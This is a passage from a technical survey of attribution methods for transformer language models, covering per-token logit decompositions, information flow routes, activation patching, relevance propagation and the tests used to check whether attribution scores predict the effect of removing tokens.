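The two splits can give a part opposite signs. If the inputs are 3 and −4, their sum is −1, where GELU slopes slightly downward. The tangent split then gives the first token −0.250, while the proportional split gives it 0.476.

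This choice doesn't affect the results for OPT, which uses ReLU. The tangent to ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and passes through the origin in both cases, so the two splits are identical. They would differ in GPT-2, which uses GELU.

### What "exact" means

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact for nearly all current transformers, because it only requires the activation function to have a derivative almost everywhere. The parts add up to the model's actual logits, but they would do so for any slope with a matching intercept, so a correct total doesn't show that the split is the right one.

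A correct total also doesn't show what the model would do without a token. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from one token and −2 from the rest of the text. Its output is 1, which the method splits into 3 and −2. Subtracting the token's part leaves −2, but rerunning the unit without the token gives 0, because ReLU can't produce negative values.

GELU has the same problem, and neither split handles it reliably. The next table starts from the GELU unit above and removes one part at a time.

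| Part removed | Output left by tangent split | Output left by proportional split | Output when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.409 | −1.683 | −0.046 |
| −2 | 3.008 | 2.524 | 2.996 |

The tangent is accurate when removing a part barely changes the slope. This is true of very small parts. It also happens to be true of the −2 here, because GELU is nearly straight between 1 and 3.

The method also holds the attention weights and the standard deviations fixed at their values from the full run. Like ALTI-Logit, it therefore gives the second "John" in the indirect object task no credit for changing where later heads attend.

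### Change in log probability

To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its logits and recalculate the probability of the next word $w$:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k=\log_2 P(w\mid z_i)-\log_2 P(w\mid z_i-z_{i\leftarrow k}).$$

A value of 1 means that subtracting the token's part halves the word's probability, and a negative value means that subtracting it raises the probability. Negative values were much less common and had no clear interpretation, so the study focuses on high values. For a word made of several tokens, the changes in its tokens' log probabilities are summed. The parts from several context tokens can also be subtracted together.

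Oh and Schuler calculated this measure with OPT-125M, a decoder released in 2022, for about 163 million pairs of tokens from mixed English texts and 26 million from the *Wall Street Journal*. The measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and with the lengths of gradients. The correlation with attention weights was highest in the first layer, where attention hasn't yet mixed the vectors.

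One reason ΔLP and gradients differ is that gradients shrink toward zero when a model is confident. Suppose only two words are possible, and the right one leads by 10 logits, all from one token. Its probability is 0.99995, and a small change to the logits barely affects it. Subtracting that token's whole contribution lowers the probability to 0.5, so ΔLP is 1. But ΔLP can miss redundant evidence. If two tokens each add 10 logits to the lead, subtracting either one leaves the probability at 0.99995, so both appear unimportant.

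### Word association, syntax and coreference

Oh and Schuler then examined which kinds of context words matter most to OPT-125M. For each predicted word in the mixed collection, they kept the context word with the highest ΔLP, which gave 162,882 observations. They fitted a regression to these values, starting with the predicted word's position, its log probability, and its distance from the context word. They then added four factors in order of how much each improved the fit.

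Two of the factors were versions of pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. One counted adjacent words, and the other counted words in the same document. The remaining factors were whether the words had a direct grammatical link (syntactic dependency) and whether they belonged to expressions for the same person or thing (coreference).

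| Factor | Gain in log-likelihood, added on its own | Gain after the factors above it |
|---|---|---|
| Association between adjacent words | 6,151 | 6,151 |
| Association within documents | 5,076 | 3,195 |
| Syntactic dependency | 3,860 | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 239 | 26 |

Word association, such as "wedding" helping to predict "groom", explained the most variation. It also explained about half of what syntax explained on its own. The gain for coreference may be small partly because coreference applies to few pairs of words, which limits how much of the total variation it can explain even if it matters a great deal for those pairs.

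More distant context words had higher ΔLP. Oh and Schuler conclude that the model can use words far back in the text, and that these words contribute a lot when it does. Selection may also explain part of this pattern, because the regression includes only the top-ranked word for each prediction. A distant word may rank first only when its contribution is large, whereas a nearby word can rank first with a modest value if no other word contributes much.

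In a second test, they used ΔLP to find grammatically linked words and earlier mentions of the same person or thing. For example, if a word had two grammatical links to earlier words in its sentence, they selected the two words with the highest ΔLP. The baseline for grammatical links was a random choice of earlier words in the sentence, and the baseline for earlier mentions was the most recent word with the same part of speech.

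| Relationship | Precision with ΔLP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.55% | 36.02% |
| Parts of a compound | 80.44% | 39.56% |
| Verb and direct object | 70.43% | 22.01% |
| Determiner and noun | 52.03% | 36.52% |
| All dependencies | 56.20% | 29.22% |
| Earlier mention, for a singular proper noun | 61.21% | 23.19% |
| Earlier mention, for a personal pronoun | 26.55% | 36.80% |
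| Earlier mention, for a possessive pronoun | 23.29% | 36.45% |
| All coreference | 38.21% | 28.65% |

Precision was highest for compounds and adjectives, which also had the strongest word associations. Oh and Schuler therefore suggest that the model's apparent sensitivity to syntax may largely be an effect of association. Direct objects are an exception, with high precision but below-average association with the verb. The good result for proper nouns probably comes from repetition, since 69% of the singular ones repeated the main word of an earlier mention.

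ΔLP measures a pronoun's probability against the whole vocabulary, so a word that makes any pronoun likely can rank above the name that determines whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". The pronoun scores therefore don't show that OPT fails to use information about whom a pronoun refers to. In GPT-2, value patching showed that such names and earlier pronouns do affect which pronoun the model predicts.

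These findings describe one small model from 2022 on English text. No one seems to have repeated the analysis on a large current model, so the findings are mainly of historical interest as evidence about how language models use context.

### Decompositions of larger models

Later studies changed how the method splits feed-forward networks, partly because newer models use a different kind. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied a similar decomposition to several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with sizes up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. Many of these models have no biases in their linear layers, and a line through the origin adds no intercept, so the calculation needs no bias vector. With attention weights, normalization and activation values fixed, each input embedding $x_k$ passes through one matrix:

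$$y=\sum_k x_kJ_k .$$

The sum matched the models' output vectors with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard precision. A model's ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, did not reproduce the output, because it describes a tangent to the whole model and a tangent generally has an intercept. Golden notes that the match holds only for the exact input used to calculate the matrices.

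The matrices also show what a model does with each token's vector. They have very low rank, so a few directions account for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions corresponded to words about bridges and local geography.

In Llama's feed-forward units, whose output is $g(s)\,r$, Golden fixes the factor $g(s)$, so a token gets credit only for its part of $r$. If token A supplies all of $s=3$ and token B supplies all of $r=2$, the output is 5.72 and B gets all the credit, although the unit would produce nothing without A. Extending the tangent method to both factors gives 6.53 to A, 5.72 to B and −6.53 to the bias vector, so A gets credit only because an equal negative amount goes to the bias vector.

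*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the slope with a softmax. At each hidden unit, it scores how strongly each token's part activates the unit and converts the scores into positive shares of the unit's output. In the GELU example, scores of 3 and −2 give the first token 0.836 and the second 0.006. The sum is still correct, but the second token, which lowered the unit's output, now appears to have raised it slightly. Tokens that contributed nothing also receive a share: if one token scores 3 and 100 others score zero, the others together get 83% of the output.

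Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic and justify it by results on Llama-2-7B with short factual prompts. Removing the top 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% on average with the softmax, compared with 59.4% when they divided each unit's output linearly. The advantage may not hold for every kind of text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, DePass beat random rankings on factual prompts and reading questions but did worse than random on film reviews.

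Because the parts remain vectors, researchers can trace more than a word's logit. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to find a direction that separates true from false information in a model's hidden states. They then gave models false statements before questions, traced that direction back to the input tokens and masked the tokens that contributed most. On one dataset, the false statements reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 72.2% to 9.5%. Masking the traced tokens raised it to 55.6%, compared with 33.3% for an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens. On the other dataset, however, the earlier method worked better for the two Qwen2 models.

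*Layer-wise Target Propagation* reduces the cost by working backward. Once the attention weights and activations are fixed, the model is linear, so

$$(x_kJ_k)\cdot U_w=x_k\cdot(J_kU_w).$$

One can also carry the output vector $U_w$ of a single word down to the input, instead of carrying every token's vector up to the output, and take the dot product of the vector that arrives at each position with that position's embedding. This requires only one vector per position, but a new backward pass for each word of interest. The backward pass also goes through the queries and keys, so tokens such as the second "John" get some credit for changing the attention weights, but the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

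Two other studies adapted the idea to different models. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) used Oh and Schuler's tangent line to separate source-side from target-side content in transformer vectors. *LaTIM* (2025) developed a token-level decomposition for Mamba, a type of language model without attention.

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, combined the matrices for all pairs of positions into one operator $T_X$ and asked how well it works away from the original input $X$. With $F$ for the model and $\epsilon$ for a change to the input, they proved that

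$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\|\le\|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\|+\|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\| .$$

The last term is the actual change in the model's output, which is also the error from predicting no change. The bound therefore can't show that the operator predicts the effect of a change more accurately than this baseline.

An experiment on Pythia-1B gives some evidence that the operator is useful for new inputs. Atad and colleagues averaged the operators from three examples of a relation, such as an occupation and its usual workplace, and applied the result to new examples of the same length. For most relations, this reproduced the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method did, though both were close to chance for some. Memory limited their experiments to models of about 1 billion parameters. For a text of 128 tokens, the full operator for Pythia-1B would contain about 69 billion numbers,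 so they calculated only the part for a single output position.

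## Tracing information routes through GPT-2 and Llama 2

Splitting the final hidden state by input token gives each token's contribution to a prediction, but not the attention heads and layers that carried it. Ferrando and Voita (2024) tracked these in *Information Flow Routes* by treating a language model as a network of connections and extracting, for each prediction, the small part that seemed to matter most.

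### The graph and the search

In the graph, each token position has two nodes per layer: its vector after the attention block and its vector after the feed-forward network. The edges are the operations that write to these vectors. A node after attention has one edge for each pair of a head and a token that head can attend to, plus one for the residual connection. At the 15th token of a prompt, the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small therefore provide 180 edges. A node after the feed-forward network has two edges, one for the network's output and one for the residual connection.

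Each node is the sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges. Ferrando and Voita score an edge with the share formula from ALTI, which measures how close one part is to the whole sum. They then search from the top of the model downward:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
2. Calculate the share of every edge that leads into it.
3. Keep the edges with shares above a threshold τ, along with the nodes they come from.
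4. Repeat the last two steps for each of those nodes until the search reaches the input embeddings.

The edges that remain are the information flow routes. A single run of the model supplies all the vectors the search needs.

### How the residual competes with the heads

The shares of the residual connection and all the heads are fractions of the same sum, so a head's share depends partly on the size of the residual. Suppose the residual carries (6, 0), head A adds (0, 2) and head B adds (0, 1), each by reading one earlier token. The sum is (6, 3), and the shares are 67% for the residual, 22% for head A and 11% for head B. If the residual were (60, 0), the shares would be 95%, 3% and 2%. With a threshold of 4%, neither head would stay in the graph, although both add the same vectors as before.

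Heads are also at a disadvantage compared with feed-forward networks, which generally receive larger shares because the graph counts each network as a single edge but splits attention's output by head and by source token. Ferrando and Voita note that one could set separate thresholds for the two, but they did not try this.

### What activation patching measures

Researchers usually find the parts of a model that matter for a task with activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from a contrasting prompt. In the indirect object prompt about Mary and John, for example, the contrasting version might replace the second "John" with a third name. If $c(x)$ is a component's output on the original prompt $x$, $\tilde{x}$ is the contrasting prompt, and $m$ is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the component's effect is

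$$m(x)-m\big(x \mid c(x)\leftarrow c(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Patching measures how much the prediction depends on how a component's output differs between two prompts. A head that adds the same vector in both has an effect of zero, even if the model couldn't predict any name without it. Information flow routes can include such a head because they are computed from a single prompt.

Patching also needs a new run of the model for every component or connection it tests. Other heads may compensate for the change, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads. Tracing routes avoids this compensation because it doesn't intervene on the model, but for the same reason it can't show that the prediction depends on an edge.

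### Indirect objects and later years

Ferrando and Voita first compared their routes with circuits other researchers had found by patching GPT-2 Small. They counted how often each head appeared in the routes at a threshold of 3%. On the indirect object task, the routes consisted mostly of heads from the circuit Wang and colleagues described, which includes the name-mover heads and the duplicate-token heads that detect the repeated name.

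Several heads outside that circuit appeared in nearly every route. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for prompts with three different names, these general heads disappeared. Previous-token heads, which mainly attend to the preceding token, were important for both kinds of prompt, so they aren't specific to the task either.

Subtracting frequencies can miss differences that patching could reveal, because the frequencies measure how often a head appears in the routes, not what it writes. If a head copies "Mary" in one prompt and "Bob" in another with equal strength, the difference in frequency is zero, but exchanging its outputs could change the prediction.

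The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Michael Hanna and colleagues traced this task by patching in 2023, using prompts whose first year ends in "01" as the contrast. The routes again included the heads they had found, along with many others. But those heads were just as important in the "01" prompts, so subtracting the frequencies did not distinguish them from the others. They were less important when the first year ended in "00", so using those prompts as the contrast did distinguish them.

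Ferrando and Voita explain that "01" still requires a comparison because "00" would be a wrong continuation. But "00" is also wrong after a year ending in "00", so this doesn't fully account for the result. Something else about round years, such as how often they occur in text, could be responsible.

They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast that people choose. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it compares how often heads appear in the routes and does not repeat the patching with "00". In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) accept this dependence and treat the contrasting prompt as a large part of what defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. On this view, two contrasts may give different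 results because they define different tasks.

Ferrando and Voita calculated the routes for 50 indirect object prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method. The speed advantage over attribution patching is smaller, since that method uses gradients to estimate the effects of all replacements at once and, in its simplest form, also needs only a few runs of the model.

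### Routes in Llama 2-7B

The method needs no contrasting prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and recorded the share of each head and feed-forward network at every token. To see which tokens had similar patterns, they used t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a plane.

Function words, such as prepositions and determiners, clustered by part of speech. Nouns, verbs and other content words mostly shared one large cluster, perhaps because their processing depends more on the surrounding text. The patterns depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's.

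The first piece of a word and its later pieces had clearly different patterns, which two types of head help explain. Ferrando and Voita called a head a previous-token head if more than half of its contribution came from the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Subword-merging heads, which occur in the lower layers, bring information from a word's earlier pieces to its later ones and contribute almost nothing at the first piece. They were also among the most important heads in their layers.

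Heads and feed-forward networks were most active near the bottom of the model and became less active toward the top, except for the last feed-forward network, which had a very large share. Ferrando and Voita suggest that lower layers extract general information while higher ones perform more specialized operations. But a growing residual could produce the same decline, as in the example with heads A and B.

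The residual may also explain an unusual cluster in which 823 of 826 tokens were the first period in a text. At these tokens, the shares of all heads and feed-forward networks were close to zero except in the first and last few layers. Later tokens attended heavily to the period, as they do to the marker at the beginning of a text. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

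These periods appear to be attention sinks. If they have the extremely long residual vectors that Sun and colleagues found in most layers of the same model, anything those layers add will be a tiny share of the resulting vector.

Ferrando and Voita then compared ordinary web text (C4) with code, arithmetic and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on C4, and other heads were important for code and for non-English text. Addition and subtraction used mostly the same heads, but a few were active in only one. No head seemed to specialize in a single language.

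Ferrando and Voita decoded the main output directions of the specialized heads' weight matrices into words to see what those heads output. Heads for code tended to produce terms such as "return", "Xcode" and "iPhone", while heads for non-English text tended to produce words from several languages. This evidence comes from the model's weights, so it is partly independent of the routes. It suggests what the heads do when they are active, but Ferrando and Voita did not test whether disabling them made the model worse at arithmetic or code.

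### English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Same But Different* whether a model uses the same heads for the same task in English and Chinese. They used both information flow routes and path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the connections between components.

For the indirect object task, Zhang and colleagues ran BLOOM-560M on 50 prompts in each of two languages and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. These counts had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English prompts and an unrelated English task. Path patching also found nearly the same circuit in both languages. The 0.48 is still substantial, and they suspect it comes from heads that are important in many tasks. In their experience, the routes tend to include more general components and form larger circuits than those found by patching.

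The other task required the past tense, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where the next word should be "walked". Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so no pair of Chinese prompts could isolate the tense change for path patching. Tracing information routes doesn't require such a pair. In Qwen2-0.5B, path patching on the English prompts identified two heads in layer 19 that promote past-tense verbs, and one of them appeared frequently in the English routes but not in the Chinese ones.

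A head in layer 21 appeared often in both English and Chinese. It promotes the verb the model has to repeat, whatever the verb's form, so comparing tenses would tend to hide it. Zhang and colleagues found it and two similar heads by measuring how strongly each head's output favoured the verbs. When they disabled these three copy heads, the correct past-tense verbs fell in the model's ranking of possible next words by an average of 142 places in English and 202 places in Chinese.

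Disabling the two past-tense heads hardly changed the rank of the correct English verb, but present-tense verbs rose by an average of 83 places. In this case, the general copy heads in the routes, which both tenses need, therefore did more to produce the right verb than the heads that distinguish the tenses.

### What the threshold and the shares leave out

The threshold applies separately to each combination of head and source token, so it can remove a head that gathers information from many tokens. Suppose head A in the earlier example collects its vector (0, 2) equally from ten tokens instead of one. Each of its ten edges then has a share of 2.2%, so a threshold of 3% removes them all. Head B stays in the graph with a share of 11%, although head A adds twice as much.

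A vision-language example suggests that weak connections can matter together. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a photograph supported an answer that depended on an officer's cap. Counting only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the words the model had generated raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, and its paths run between tokens rather than between layers, but any method that discards weak edges can miss their combined effect in the same way.

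The threshold also applies to each edge separately, so the graph can keep a path that carries almost nothing and leave out one that carries far more. With a threshold of 4%, three successive edges with shares of 5% all pass, even though their shares multiply to about 0.01%. An edge with a 3% share of the final vector doesn't pass.

Treating each feed-forward network as a single unit hides another part of the computation. When Zhang and colleagues disabled these networks in the last few layers of Qwen2-0.5B, the share of English past-tense prompts for which the model's top prediction was correct fell from 58% to 18%, while the Chinese result barely changed. The networks evidently help choose the English verb form. The graph represents each network as one edge from a position to itself, so it doesn't show which hidden units or earlier tokens were responsible.

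The shares also measure closeness to the next vector rather than an effect on the predicted word. The search starts from the complete final vector, so it finds the same routes whether one is studying the logit of "Mary" or of "John". An edge that decides between the names can fall below the threshold.

Like ALTI-Logit, the method treats attention weights as fixed, so a head's share doesn't measure its effect on where other heads attend. Heads that matter mainly through this effect on the name-mover heads can still appear in the routes if their vectors are large enough.

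### Circuit tests on newer models

Mueller and colleagues tested how well routes and other methods identify the connections a model needs for a task. They adapted the routes to score connections between components and built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They replaced everything outside each circuit with values from a contrasting prompt and measured how much of the model's original logit difference remained. The score is the average distance from full recovery across all sizes, so lower is better. The table shows selected results, with a version of attribution patching for comparison.

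| Task and model | Routes | Random circuit | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
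| Difficult science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The routes beat random circuits in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, but attribution patching did much better in all of them. The test favours methods that use the contrasting prompt. A general component does much the same in both prompts, so leaving it out of the circuit does little harm, while including it takes up space. This can explain why the routes did worse than attribution patching, but not why they did worse than random circuits on the indirect object task in Gemma and Llama.

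Mueller and colleagues also tested the routes on a small model they had trained to follow a known circuit. The routes ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it about 71% of the time, compared with 81% for the best method and 44% for random scores. The routes contain information about which connections matter, but they are a poor substitute for patching when a suitable contrast exists.

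### Following a model through training

The routes take little compute to extract, so they are useful for comparing many versions of a model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) applied them to 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and to the finished model, using simple facts such as the capital of Canada. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of 1,024 during training. Heads that contributed to many kinds of token appeared first, and more specialized ones appeared later.

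The heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most. Of all the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only 20% had it in both. But that snapshot was taken less than a third of the way through training, so the low overlap doesn't show that these heads change quickly.

All 32 feed-forward networks were active throughout, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may partly reflect their high threshold for these networks and their treatment of each network as a single component. Each network contains thousands of hidden units, so it is likely to contribute to almost everything even if individual units are specialized.

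They also report that the method can't handle the Pythia models, which calculate attention and the feed-forward output in parallel. The graph assumes that one follows the other. The share formula works for any sum, so a version with one node per layer should be possible, with the shares of the feed-forward network and the heads calculated from the same sum.

### Long answers from reasoning models

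Models that reason step by step pose a different difficulty, because a final answer depends largely on text the model has just written. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, developed FlashTrace to follow the answer back through this text to the prompt, and tested it on Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the same closeness measure as the routes, but explains a whole span of tokens at once. If $v_j$ is a head's transformed vector for source token $j$, its total contribution to a span $S$ is

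$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j=v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j},$$

so the program needs to calculate $v_j$ only once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while explaining each token separately with the routes took over 38 minutes.

After scoring the tokens that led to the answer, FlashTrace makes another pass to explain the reasoning tokens, weighting each by its score. If the first pass attributes 10% of the answer to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the next attributes 40% of the reasoning to the prompt, the prompt's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46%.

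The extra pass made a large difference in tests where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. Pan and colleagues measured the share of relevant tokens that were among the 10% with the highest scores. It was 14% to 25% with the original routes and 51% to 76% with FlashTrace, depending on the length and number of chains.

FlashTrace still measures closeness, so it can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) instead gives each token a positive or negative score based on how masking the context changes the log-probability of the response. In tasks that required retrieving facts hidden in a long text, this method found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace on the attention-based model tested.

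## Whether measured contributions predict the effect of removing tokens

If a token contributed a lot to a prediction, removing it should usually change the prediction. The grammar tests used to evaluate ALTI-Logit didn't measure this effect. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare more methods, some with grammar tests and some by removing tokens. The best method depends on the model, the dataset and the details of the test.

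### How relevance propagation works

The main alternative to ALTI-Logit in the comparison by Arras and colleagues is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. LRP starts with a logit, or the difference between two logits, and passes this value backward through the model, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens.

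In a linear layer, which computes $z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

Suppose two inputs add 3 and −1 to a unit, giving it a value of 2. If the unit's relevance is 4 logits, it is split in proportion to these contributions, so the inputs receive 6 and −2 logits. A bias also receives a proportional share, which is not assigned to any token.

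The remaining rules make the rest of the model linear. At an activation function, the relevance of the output passes unchanged to the input. Like ALTI-Logit, LRP treats normalization divisors and attention weights as constants, so all the relevance in attention goes to the value vectors.

Arras and colleagues proved that freezing these quantities and multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result. For GPT-2, LRP therefore gives each token the same logit as splitting the final hidden state with the proportional line instead of the tangent.

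AttnLRP changes the rule for products. Where a weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance. The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax. With $u_i$ for the attention scores and $\alpha_i$ for the weights, the rule is

$$R_{u_i}=u_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i}-\alpha_i\sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big).$$

The relevance continues from the attention scores to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing attention to other tokens. The amounts no longer add up exactly, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

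### Does the treatment of feed-forward layers explain the results?

ALTI-Logit ranked the verb's subject highest on GPT-2, and AttnLRP did so on Llama 3.2. Arras and colleagues also calculated how much of the positive credit was assigned to the subject.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% | 37% | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 40% | 41% | 35% | 15% |
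| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 22% | 39% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 24% | 36% | 13% |

LRP does slightly better than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 by this measure. ALTI-Logit ranks the subject higher than LRP does on that model, but doesn't assign the subject a larger share of the total attribution.

Only LRP and AttnLRP trace the feed-forward network's output back to the tokens, which may explain some of the differences but not all of them. When the score is the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit beats LRP on the smaller Llama model and loses to it on the larger one, although the two models have the same design. AttnLRP also does worse than LRP on both GPT-2 models and much better on both Llama models, even though both methods trace the feed-forward networks.

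The rule for products may matter more. Llama's feed-forward units multiply two projections of their input, so the rule presumably affects them as well as attention, whereas GPT-2's units don't contain such a product. Arras and colleagues tested neither explanation. Running LRP with the feed-forward terms left unassigned, as in ALTI-Logit, would separate the effect of those layers from the other differences.

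Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop AttnLRP. The GPT-2 result was unfavourable to AttnLRP, which makes a bias in the method's favour less likely.

Compute requirements give little reason to choose one method over another. ALTI-Logit needs two forward passes, and LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. The frozen-gradient version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an older implementation, but the study did not time ALTI-Logit.

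### Removal and retention tests

A removal test deletes or blanks the highest-ranked tokens and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A retention test keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the probability remains.

When a passage states the answer in two sentences, blanking one of them may barely change the answer's probability, while keeping only that one may preserve nearly all of it. The two tests can therefore disagree about how much that sentence matters.

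*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses both tests to evaluate the backward method it proposes. The paper replaces token embeddings with zeros, averages the results over different numbers of tokens, and subtracts the removal score from the retention score. The table gives this difference for Llama-3.1-8B; higher is better.

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
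| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention weights, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A random ranking should score about zero, because blanking a random 30% of a text is the same as keeping a random 70%. But it scores 8.6 on the factual prompts, perhaps because they contain so few tokens. The random row is therefore a better baseline than zero.

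Rollout, the routes and DePass, which all count the residual connection, did worse than plain attention weights on every dataset. Although counting the residual describes the model more accurately, it isn't enough by itself to produce a more useful ranking of tokens.

The study covers six models, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B. Rollout and the routes scored below random on the factual prompts in all six models, but above random on reading questions in all four models tested on them. The study doesn't explain the difference. Rollout's bias toward opening tokens is not an obvious cause, since factual prompts often begin with their subject. Neither method takes the answer word into account, but plain attention weights don't either.

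DePass was less consistent. On the factual prompts, it was the best method for Qwen3-4B but did worse than random for Qwen2.5-32B. Target propagation came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Target propagation's strong removal scores on Llama also indirectly support AttnLRP, although *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does not include AttnLRP in the comparison. By default, target propagation sends half the credit in attention through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. In the feed-forward units, it divides the credit equally between the two projections. AttnLRP's rules produce the same proportions, and the two methods treat the softmax in the same way. AttnLRP also did best on grammar on Llama.

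Changing the proportions shows how much each part matters. The next table gives the total for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, from a separate run in which the default setting scored higher than in the main comparison.

| What the method treats as fixed | Total |
|---|---|
| Neither attention weights nor feed-forward gates | 38.3 |
| Attention weights | 28.4 |
| Feed-forward gates | 26.2 |
| Both | 27.4 |

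Here the treatment of feed-forward layers clearly affects the result, about as much as the treatment of attention does. Letting credit pass through only one of the two is barely better than holding both fixed.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* also ranked attention heads and feed-forward units and then removed or kept them. Ranking by the length of their output vectors beat the information flow routes method in all 12 comparisons, though only narrowly in a few. On Llama-3.1-8B, the totals for factual prompts were 67.2 for vector length and 34.4 for information flow routes.

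A selection of these internal parts can have a high retention score without reproducing the model's behaviour. With Qwen2.5-32B on factual prompts, target propagation scored 187.6, where 100 would match the answer's original probability. The selected parts gave the answer a higher probability than the whole model did, presumably because the selection left out parts that lower it.

### When a score rises because more text remains

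Some tests use the size of each attribution score as well as the order of the tokens. They keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and set it to zero otherwise. With $d$ for the distance between the new output probabilities and the original ones, the scores are

$$\text{retention}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d_{\text{kept}}}{d_{\text{blank}}}\right),\qquad \text{removal}=\frac{d_{\text{removed}}}{d_{\text{blank}}},$$

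where "blank" means that every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan pointed out a flaw in these tests. A method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so its retention score can rise even if it doesn't identify which words matter. Their results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B show that the flaw is serious. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

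| Method | Expected words kept | Original retention score | Controlled retention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores ranked second and value zeroing ranked last. Value zeroing kept eight words on average, while the random scores kept 80.

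The controlled version raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a set target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers the expected number of words kept from 1.4 to 1.06 without changing the words' ranking. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and averaged the results, so the two score columns are on different scales. With the amount of text controlled, value zeroing rose to second place and random fell to last.

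In this control, no method was clearly best at retention for both Llama and Mistral across five datasets. On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random selection at retention only when they kept roughly 50% to 65% of the text. The methods may have misidentified the most important words, or the model may need much of the surrounding text regardless of which words matter.

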